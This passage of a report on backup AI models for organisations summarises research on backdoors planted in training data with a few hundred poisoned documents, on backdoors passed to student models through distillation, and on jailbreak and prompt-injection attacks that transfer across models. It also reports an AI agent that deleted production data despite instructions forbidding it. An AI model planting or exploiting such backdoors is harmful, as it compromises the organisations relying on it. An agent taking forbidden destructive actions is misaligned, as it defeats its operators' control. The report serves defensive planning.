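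The researchers also found 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with a text like that needs to know little about which model an organisation uses. But the researchers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL and on none of the closed models, so an attack that works on one model may not work on others.

These transfer rates probably overstate the danger in normal use. Every attack in the rerun had already beaten at least one model, whereas most attempts in the competition failed. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker usually would not. They could also adapt an idea that worked on one model to the next, which makes the models' weaknesses look more alike than they are. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from only 44 attacks, so chance could move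 them by 10 or 15 percentage points.

Resistance also varied with the task and the version of the model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2 percent of attempts when it was operating a computer through screenshots, but in 8.9 percent when it was calling tools through text. In the rerun, 45 percent of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap may exist because participants had built some of the attacks for the older model and none for the newer one. Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the developers have released newer models since the results in the table. The exact rates will have changed, so they are a poor basis for choosing a backup.

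### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish documents that link a trigger phrase to some unwanted behaviour and wait for developers to collect them. A model that learns the link has a backdoor. If two developers collect the same documents, their models may have the same backdoor even if the companies share no staff, software or machines.

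Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. A team that included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. For the two smaller sizes, the team also varied the amount of clean text. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

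The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a number that is low when each word is easy to predict from the words before it and high when the text is gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. They saw no successful attack with 100 documents.

The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the backdoor. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016 percent.

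The experiment tested the effect of model size, but the models also differed in random seed and amount of clean text. All of them learned the same backdoor from a few hundred poisoned documents. If the primary and backup models differ only in these ways, and both developers trained on the poisoned documents, the differences offer little protection.

Two real companies would be less certain to end up with the same backdoor. Each company filters its data differently, so one might discard the poisoned documents that the other keeps. Later training may also weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted another backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and it gradually became less reliable as they continued training on clean text. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the largest open-weight models. Souly and colleagues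 showed that the attack needs few documents, which makes it practical to attempt, but they did not test whether the backdoor would survive everything a commercial developer does before release.

Poison can also enter during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so one contractor could pass the same poison to several clients. The researchers caution that less is known about how practical this kind of attack would be.

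Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the test inputs do not contain the trigger. If the trigger makes both of the insurer's models write gibberish, staff will notice quickly, but they will have no working model to switch to. A backdoor that made both models approve certain claims would be harder to notice, and comparing the models' answers would not reveal it because the answers would match.

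### Weaknesses inherited from another model

Many companies make their products by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model. Two products fine-tuned from the same model start with identical parameters, so both will have any weakness in the original model unless fine-tuning removes it.

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, creates a looser relationship between models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can also pick up traits that do not appear in those outputs. In the best-known example, described in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference passed on when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1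 to a Qwen model.

A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why the base model matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On the number sequences, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own shift is

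Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. It is positive whenever the shift has changed the teacher's answers on the number sequences at all. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, and can pick up the liking for owls along with the number patterns. The argument does not apply if the two models start from different parameters, because the teacher's shift then has no particular meaning when applied to the student's parameters.

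Later experiments suggest that a shared base model makes a large difference to transfer but is not strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between different models, most of them with only 160 million parameters. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When the teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference was stronger than in every control in 97 percent of runs. Between two different designs, Pythia and OLMo, this happened in 14 percent of runs. The typical gain in those runs was also much smaller, at 2.5 percentage points compared with 35.3 for the same model.

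Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can partly pass to a student in the same way as a harmless preference for owls. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, and trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In this experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which hold more information than the finished text. The researchers also passed on the backdoor through plain text, using a teacher they had altered differently, but that took 4.5 million number sequences.

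Other researchers think the effect is too fragile to matter much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. When they trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when those instructions matched its training, and in 12.9 percent when the researchers left them out. Tang and colleagues disagree about LoRA, because they saw the effect in a small Pythia model after training all its parameters.

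On this evidence, hidden inheritance is most plausible when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one from the same base. If the insurer's backup were a small model made this way from its primary, a backdoor in the primary might pass to it through data that looked harmless. The risk appears much smaller between unrelated models. None of these studies measured whether a student also inherits its teacher's weakness to hostile text.

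### Counting the attacks needed to break a group of models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues come closer to answering that question by counting how many attacks it takes to break a group of models before and after distillation. They call their measure Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR). Take a pool of M models and one harmful request. For each hostile version x of that request, let C(x) be the set of models it defeats. For a chosen share s of the pool,

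SAR(s) = k / M

where k is the smallest number of hostile versions whose sets C(x) together include at least sM models. A low score means that a few attacks are enough. If no collection of attacks can defeat the chosen share, the score is 1.

Suppose the insurer is comparing six models, A to F. One attack defeats A, B, C and D, another defeats D, E and F, and no single attack defeats all six. The attacker needs two attacks to defeat the whole pool, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. In a second pool of six, every attack defeats only one model. The attacker needs six attacks, so the score is 6/6, or 1. If the attacker only wants to defeat half of the pool, the scores are 1/6 for the first pool and 3/6 for the second. Testing each model separately could miss this difference, because each model in both pools has at least one attack that defeats it.

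Nobody can search every possible text for the smallest set of attacks, so the researchers estimate it. They look for one input that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they have defeated enough of the pool. This may take more attacks than necessary. Call the true minimum k\* and the estimate k̂, and suppose that each search finds an input that defeats at least a fraction α of the models that the best input would have defeated. Then

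k\* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + (ln τ)/α) k\*

where τ is the number of models the attacker has to defeat. With eight models and perfect searches (α = 1), the estimate could still be about three times the true minimum. In practice nobody knows α, so the estimate says only that this many attacks are enough. A better attacker might need fewer.

The researchers first tried the measure on simple image classifiers that recognise handwritten digits. It took more distinct attacks to break a pool of 20 classifiers with different designs and training than a pool of 20 that differed only in their random starting parameters. When the researchers then trained the varied classifiers on labels from a single teacher model, the pool became easier to break with a few attacks, although the success rate of attacks on individual classifiers hardly changed.

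They then tested pools of language models on 100 harmful requests. One pool had eight models from five developers, and another had five Qwen models and one Llama model. The researchers trained every model in each pool on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and then on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. The last column of the table gives the published scores as numbers of attacks.

| Pool | Training | Mean number of attacks to break every model | Mean number of attacks to break half |
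|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | Original models | 5.408 | 2.04 |
| Eight models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 4.072 | 1.49 |
| Eight models | After Claude Opus 4.6 outputs as well | 3.824 | 1.40 |
| Six models | Original models | 3.258 | 1.22 |
| Six models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 3.072 | 1.21 |
| Six models | After Claude Opus 4.6 outputs as well | 1.728 | 1.01 |

The eight-model pool declined mostly in the first round of training and the six-model pool mostly in the second, so neither teacher was consistently worse. The original models were not very diverse. About two attacks were enough to break half of the eight, even though the models came from five companies. This fits the competition results, in which attacks that worked on one developer's models often worked on another's, with no known distillation between them.

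Some of the fall may have occurred because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals whatever the data, and a pool of weaker models takes fewer attacks to break. The measure also counts a model as defeated without any attack if it answers the original harmful request. Results from a third pool, of ten small language models, suggest that weaker individual models explain only part of the fall. After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, the pool's score for breaking 85 percent of its models fell by 15.0 percent, while the average resistance of the individual models fell by 5.3 percent. An organisation that tested its models one at a time would have seen only the 5.3 percent fall.

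The researchers' estimate of the score is also uncertain. They can only report the attacks they find, so the score might fall because distillation makes a model's weaknesses easier to find, rather than because the models share more of them. The main attacks used the models' probabilities for each next token, which an attacker can read from an open-weight model but usually not in full from a hosted one. The work is a preprint from October 2026. It covers users who try to get harmful answers, whereas the insurer worries more about a stranger's email containing instructions for its model. Models that share one of these weaknesses may not share the other.

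An organisation with one primary and one backup has a pool of two models. If both normally refuse a request, the score for breaking both is 1/2 when a single attack defeats them and 1 otherwise. A score of 1 may mean that each model needs its own attack, or that at least one of them withstood everything the tester tried, and either is good for a backup. If one attack defeated both models on 40 out of 100 test requests, the average score would be 0.8. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report scores only for pools of six or more models, so an organisation would have to test its own pair.

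## Deciding which tasks need a backup model

Few organisations need a backup for everything they do with AI. A marketing team can wait until the afternoon for its copy, but Hugging Face's responders were tracing an intruder and could not wait for a supplier to adjust its filters. It is therefore best for an organisation to list the tasks that use AI, record how long each can stop and how much harm a wrong action would do, and then pick a level of backup for each.

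### Listing and ranking the tasks

Building the list from the work people do is safer than building it from the organisation's AI contracts, because one contract may serve a dozen tasks and some models are built into products bought for other reasons. Each entry should name the model, the company that runs it and whatever else the task needs. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia mentions prompts, configuration data and the documents a model retrieves. For agents, he adds service accounts, API keys and the systems that manage logins. The insurer's backup, for example, cannot summarise a claim if it cannot sign in to the claims database.

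Thiemann suggests working out the "minimum viable company", meaning the services a business must restore to keep operating. An AI service that handles customers' orders probably belongs on that list, but an experimental chatbot for staff does not. For each service, continuity planners set a recovery time objective, the target time for restoring it. The people who do the work usually know best what the target should be, and it can change with the season. The insurer might leave its mail unsorted for a day in a quiet month, but only for an hour or two after a storm.

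The harm a wrong action could do needs its own entry, because it can be serious even for a task that could easily stop for a week. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) mentions a technology company whose AI agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, even though its instructions prohibited guessing and running destructive commands. A day without that agent would presumably have done the company much less harm. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the same three criteria work for this entry. For example, a person can correct a draft reply before sending it, but the organisation may never recover a mistaken payment.

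For the insurer, the finished list might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Task | How long it can stop | What a wrong action would cost | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting incoming mail | Half a day | Little, because staff can re-sort a letter | Keyword rules, then a second supplier's model |
| Drafting replies | Two days | Little, because a person reads every draft | Staff write the replies |
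| Summarising claims | One day | A handler may miss a fact and reject a valid claim | A second supplier's model |
| Paying small claims automatically | Three days | Money may go to a fraudster for good | Staff approve payments by hand |
| Reading logs during a break-in | One hour | Responders may overlook a stolen password | A model on the insurer's own machines |

The time limit determines how fast the backup has to start. The harm a wrong action could do helps determine whether software should switch models automatically. Mail sorting can switch automatically, since mistakes do little harm. Automatic payments should stop and wait for a person, because the event that disabled the primary may be an attack, and the same hostile text might also work on the backup.

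### Levels of backup

The recovery times below are rough estimates, and they assume that someone has already prepared and tested the arrangement.

| Level | Time to recover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manual or rule-based procedure | Minutes to hours | Staff time and a slower or simpler service |
| Contract with a second supplier | Minutes to hours | Setup and testing, plus usage charges during an incident |
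| Stored model that someone must start | Hours, or days if no machine is available | Storage and testing, plus a machine while the model runs |
| Model kept running | Seconds to minutes | A machine all year |
| Two models always in service | Seconds | Running and maintaining both models |

Manual and rule-based procedures are easy to overlook because they involve no AI. After Claude's outage of 2 June, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommended fallbacks that follow fixed rules. A search feature that normally uses a model can fall back to matching keywords, with a note telling users that the advanced version is offline. A keyword filter is also more secure in one respect, because it does not follow instructions in the text it processes. An email that tells an AI system to forward last month's claims has no effect on it. But a filter that looks for the word "claim" will miss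 an email from a customer who describes a burst pipe without using that word.

Manual work needs people who still know how to do it. Thoughtworks suggests checking how much a software team slows down without its coding assistant, and says that a 50 percent drop could point to gaps in documentation and training. The insurer should likewise check how much its mail room slows down without the AI model. If it has moved most of the sorting staff to other jobs, it may no longer have enough people who can carry out its manual procedure.

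A contract with a second supplier costs little while nobody uses it, because suppliers usually charge by use. But before the second supplier's model can take over a task, someone has to adapt the instructions, connect the tools and test the results. In IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*, Sahil Agarwal, who runs the AI security company Enkrypt AI, says that customers should ideally be able to switch suppliers in seconds. That is realistic only if they have done this work in advance.

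IT Brew also describes the failure of a company that supplied a finished product. The Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. By July, AllHere Education, which built it, had furloughed most of its staff, and the chatbot was offline. A contract with another model supplier would not have been enough to replace Ed, because the district would still have needed someone to build and run a chatbot that used the new model. For products like this, the backup may have to be another product or a return to the old way of working.

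A stored model is a downloaded copy of an open-weight model that the organisation starts only when it needs it. The files are large. According to the model card for *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, a compressed version of the model Hugging Face used, the main part of the model takes up 755 GB in the usual 8-bit release and 368 GB in the compressed version. Copying 755 GB to another machine takes about 10 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or an hour and 40 minutes at one gigabit. Finding a machine may take much longer, because after a large supplier fails, many of its customers may try to rent the same few types of server at once. An organisation that needs the model within hours should therefore reserve a machine beforehand.

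A stored copy also protects against a change in the developer's plans. According to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without letting anyone download it. The company says it will release the parameters after more security work, but has set no date. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 can still run it, but they cannot assume that its replacement will be available on the same terms. The terms of GLM-5.3 were already stricter than before, requiring a security review of providers with revenue above $10 billion.

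A backup model that is kept running can take over almost at once. If two models permanently share the daily work, staff also notice quickly when either one stops working properly, but each model needs enough spare capacity to take the whole load. This arrangement protects very well against outages but less well against attacks, because the second model reads live mail and is exposed to any attack in it. A stored model has no such exposure until someone starts it. A model that runs only on test data, with no connection to the live inbox, can take over quickly and still have little exposure.

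### The cost of running a capable open-weight model

GLM-5.2 has about 743 billion parameters. It uses only 39 billion of them for each token, but all of them have to be in memory. The memory this takes depends on how precisely the machine stores each number. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a setup guide for a widely used program that runs models, gives these minimums for the memory on the GPUs, the chips that do the calculations:

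| Version of GLM-5.2 | Minimum GPU memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision (16-bit) | 1,786 GB | More than one server |
| 8-bit | 893 GB | One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips (1,128 GB) |
| Mostly 4-bit | 558 GB | Nvidia B200 or B300 chips only |

A good office laptop has perhaps 32 GB of memory, so this is data-centre equipment. The successor, GLM-5.3, has the same architecture, and vLLM's *GLM-5.3* recommends the same servers, so an organisation can use a machine prepared for one model to run the other. Only the longest inputs, of up to a million tokens, need a server with eight B200 chips. The 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 can handle about half that length on eight H200s. The developers of the compressed version report that it handles the full million tokens on the same eight H200s with no measurable loss of quality, though they tested it with only one program for running models.

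GPU rental prices are high and unstable. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put an H200 at $6.88 an hour and a B200 at $9.52 in late 2026. At those prices, a server with eight H200s costs about $55 an hour, or $482,000 a year, and one with eight B200s costs about $76 an hour, or $667,000 a year. These prices are implied by market data, so actual quotes may differ. The H200 price had risen 14.7 percent in a week. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, using figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported a 160 percent rise since January, which would have left a budget set at the start of the year far too small by the end of it.

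Cheaper hardware may work. Akamai's *Preisgestaltung für Cloud GPU* lists a machine with eight RTX PRO 6000 chips at $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. Its 768 GB of GPU memory is too little for the 8-bit version but should be enough for the 4-bit one. However, vLLM's guide lists only B200 and B300 chips for the 4-bit version, so an organisation would have to test that version on this machine before relying on it.

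Starting a stored model on eight rented H200s for one eight-hour test a month would cost about $5,300 a year, roughly a ninetieth of the cost of keeping it running continuously. Neither figure includes the cost of engineers.

### A worked example

Suppose a support desk that is open day and night loses $2,000 for every hour without its AI model. It expects 20 hours of short outages a year. It also estimates a 5 percent chance that its model will be withdrawn for 18 days, or 432 hours, as Fable 5 was. Its backup model would be available in 80 percent of the lost hours and could do 90 percent of the work. All of these figures are invented except the length of the withdrawal.

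The withdrawal adds 0.05 × 432 = 21.6 expected hours to the 20 hours of outages. The expected loss is

(20 + 21.6) × $2,000 = $83,200 a year

and the backup saves

0.8 × 0.9 × $83,200 = $59,904 a year.

The desk should compare that saving with the backup's full annual cost, including testing and staff time. A second supplier might well cost less than $59,904. Running a server with eight H200s all year costs eight times as much as it saves, and would pay for itself only if the desk lost about $16,100 an hour.

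The result depends heavily on the chance of a withdrawal, which nobody knows well.

| | 5% chance of withdrawal | 1% chance of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hours lost | 41.6 | 24.32 |
| Expected loss | $83,200 | $48,640 |
| Saving from the backup | $59,904 | $35,021 |

A backup that costs $45,000 a year is worth buying only in the first case. One government order in 2026 is very little evidence for choosing between the two cases. The estimate may also overstate the loss, because Fable 5's customers could move to Opus 4.8. The desk should count the full loss from a withdrawal only if it would have no such alternative.

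The losses also vary widely from year to year, which an average doesn't show. In 19 years out of 20, the desk loses $40,000 to short outages and the backup saves $28,800. In the remaining year, it loses $904,000 and the backup saves $650,880. A company that could not survive a loss of $904,000 might sensibly pay more for the backup than the average saving of $59,904 a year, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

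The single figure of 80 percent is also a simplification. If switching takes 15 minutes and most outages last half an hour, the backup covers only half of a typical outage but almost all of an 18-day withdrawal. With 50 percent for outages and 95 percent for the withdrawal, the saving is $54,936 when the chance of withdrawal is 5 percent and $25,387 when it is 1 percent. A desk that worries mainly about short outages should therefore spend its money on switching faster.

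The sum leaves out losses from a compromised model because they do not depend on how long the model is down. Suppose an attacker gets the model to issue $300,000 in false refunds over a weekend, and staff notice on Monday. The model was available the whole time, so the sum would not include this loss, and a backup would not recover the money. If the desk then shuts the model down for three days to investigate, those 72 hours belong in the sum, provided that the backup can withstand the same attack. The desk would also need to know how likely such an attack is, and there is no good figure for that. Limits on what the model may do, such as a cap on refunds without a person's approval, are a better defence than a backup against the false refunds.

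### The case against a second model

Thoughtworks recommends several measures to companies after an outage, but treats a second model with automatic failover as optional. It warns that a second model adds complexity and engineering work, and that two models can give different results for the same request. A company therefore has to keep testing every model it might use. The insurer, for example, would have to check each change to its instructions for summarising claims on both models. If that took an engineer ten hours a week at $100 an hour, it would cost $52,000 a year, which is most of the support desk's saving in the example. Thoughtworks sells software engineering, so it has no obvious commercial reason to discourage the extra work.

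A second supplier also needs securing. It has its own accounts and API keys for an attacker to steal, and it may hold copies of the insurer's letters and claims. The joint guidance on agents warns that every component of an agentic system gives attackers another way in. A backup that protects against an outage of a few hours could therefore make data theft more likely all year.

The objection that a backup model produces weaker output applies less widely than it did. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes results from GDPval-AA, a test of professional work run by the independent company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.3 scored 1,769, compared with 1,743 for Fable 5 and 1,730 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Z.ai's table for DeepSWE, a programming test, GLM-5.3 scored 66.9, Fable 5 scored 69.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7. Z.ai chose which tests to publish, and the American companies have since released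 newer models. The choice of backup matters a great deal, because the older GLM-5.2 scored only 1,508 on GDPval-AA and 46.2 on DeepSWE. These benchmarks also don't measure how well a model summarises the insurer's claims.

Thoughtworks suggests using the same model from another host, to avoid testing two models. The insurer might normally use Claude through Anthropic and keep an account with a cloud company that also offers it. The output should stay much the same, and the second account can help when Anthropic's own interface fails. It would not have helped when Fable 5 was suspended, and it would not help against an attack on Claude itself.

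Johnny Yu of IDC argues in ITPro that AI in most companies still speeds up work that could go on without it, so restoring the essential systems should come first. But he says organisations that depend heavily on AI should consider several models with a way to switch between them, because they have few other options. They can keep copies of their prompts and past outputs, but they would still need a working model to answer new requests.

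These objections are convincing for most tasks, but weaker for the few that cannot stop and that people cannot do fast enough by hand, such as Hugging Face's log analysis. Limiting the backup to such tasks also reduces its cost. The insurer could test a second model on 200 past claims and have no backup for writing marketing copy. Some companies already run a large open-weight model for daily work and could use it as a backup for other tasks at little extra cost. According to Xataka, 2,000 engineers at the financial company Revolut program with GLM-5.3 on the company's own servers.

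### What authorities require and advise

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has made part of this planning a legal duty for banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. They must have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function, and a hosted model would normally count as such a service. The strategy must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract. Firms must also identify alternatives, plan how to move the work and data to them, and test and review their exit plans.

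The Act also covers concentration risk, the danger of depending too much on one supplier. Before signing a contract for a critical function, a firm has to consider whether it could easily replace the supplier, and whether it already relies on the same supplier or a closely connected one for other such functions. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, including using different suppliers. The Act does not require a second AI model. An insurer could meet the duty by showing that its staff can process claims by hand.

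In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from large economies, named dependence on a small number of AI suppliers as one way AI could make the financial system as a whole more fragile. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities can monitor the use of AI, including that dependence. Its recommendations do not bind individual firms. They address a problem that one firm's backup cannot solve, because if every bank has the same primary model and the same backup, all of them can lose both at once.

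The six-agency guidance on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, is wider in scope and is not legally binding. The agencies published it on 1 May 2026, and Crowell & Moring suggest that it may influence American procurement rules. For continuity, it recommends that organisations plan for failover, keep part of a service working when another part fails, and be able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. It also recommends that agents stop and refer the matter to a person in uncertain situations.

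In this guidance, the agencies do not recommend keeping an alternative model or a second supplier. Their closest suggestion is to use redundant agents that check each other's outputs, but they do not say that these should run on different models. They also advise testing how a system behaves when its tools or models change. This is part of their general advice on evaluating agents, but it would also help an organisation prepare to switch models.

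The main protection the agencies recommend is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also advise organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would have few agents whose loss mattered, and could replace most of them with manual work or fixed rules. The insurer's automatic payments would not qualify as low-risk. If the insurer keeps them anyway, the agencies say a person should give approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, whichever model proposes it.

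## Choosing a backup that fails differently

For sorting mail and summarising claims, the insurer wants a backup model from a second supplier. That helps if the first supplier has an outage or closes the account, but the second model may still make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and in 99.87 percent of those cases they chose the same wrong answer. Kim's team knew of no public statement that the two models were related. If a customer had used one as its primary model and the other as its backup, the backup would have made almost exactly the same mistakes.

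### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers faced this problem in ordinary software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification. All the programs process every input, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently. If each program fails on one input in 1,000, two independent programs fail together on one input in a million.

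In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more cases. For each case, they compared 241 results from every program with those of a trusted reference program.

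Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight programs failed. The students had worked separately, yet they gave surprisingly similar answers on a questionnaire about which parts of the problem had been hardest.

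Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Pick two programs at random. Because the programmers worked separately, both programs fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

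P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate of joint failure we would expect if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 90 percent of the insurer's letters are easy, with a 5 percent chance of failure, and 10 percent are hard, with a 55 percent chance. The average failure rate is 10 percent, so independent failures would coincide on 1 percent of letters. The actual rate of joint failure is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25 percent.

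This formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. Two AI models may find different inputs hard, so each needs its own function. Let a(x) be the probability that the primary fails on input x, and b(x) the probability that the backup does. Both are probabilities because most software picks a model's words partly at random. If the random choices for one model do not affect those for the other, both fail on x with probability a(x)b(x). Averaging over inputs gives

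P(both fail) = E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when inputs that are hard for one model also tend to be hard for the other, and negative when each model tends to be strong where the other is weak. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same equation to an AI system that writes software and another that checks it. Negative values are possible in theory. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller, who extended Eckhardt and Lee's work in 1989, with showing that deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent ones would.

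Dividing the joint failure rate by the rate under independence gives the coincident-failure ratio:

ratio = P(both fail) / (P(primary fails) × P(backup fails)) = 1 + Cov(a, b) / (E[a]E[b])

In the letters example, the ratio is 3.25. A ratio of 1 means the failures coincide as often as they would if they were independent.

Failures also coincide when AI systems write the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five AI coding products, which ran 23 models in total, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original 200-case screen, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of these tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs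 from different coding products, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Programs from several products, in all three languages, made this mistake, so changing the company or the programming language did not remove it.

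Combining different versions still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and took the majority result. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. The remaining 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved much less on a typical program than the averages suggest. About 68 percent of the groups had no failures, but the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex had none either, so any one of those programs alone would have done as well as the best groups.

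That experiment used one specification and one run of each setup. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement in reliability that would be expected if the programs failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44 percent. When every program in a group came from the same model, the figure was below 30 percent. Using different models was therefore worthwhile, but assuming independence would overstate the benefit by more than a factor of two.

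### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim's team found similar overlap when models answered questions instead of writing programs. When any two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33 percent of the time. The team also tested 349 models on a second set of questions, mostly with ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, their answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

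Even unrelated models would agree on some wrong answers, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But in the larger group of models, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when models shared a developer and 7.6 points higher when they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture.

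Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern in 130 models. They needed a measure that did not count two models as similar merely because both were usually right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on at least 81 percent of questions. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

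The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. The measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near-guess. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. Goel's team compared models of similar ability, always from different developers, and found that the score rose with ability. Harder questions explained little of the rise. The team's preliminary analysis suggested that an unusual design, such as the Mamba architecture, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

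These models date from early 2025 or before, but newer evidence comes from a field closer to the insurer's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. A vote gives the wrong answer when most models make the same mistake, even if one of them is right.

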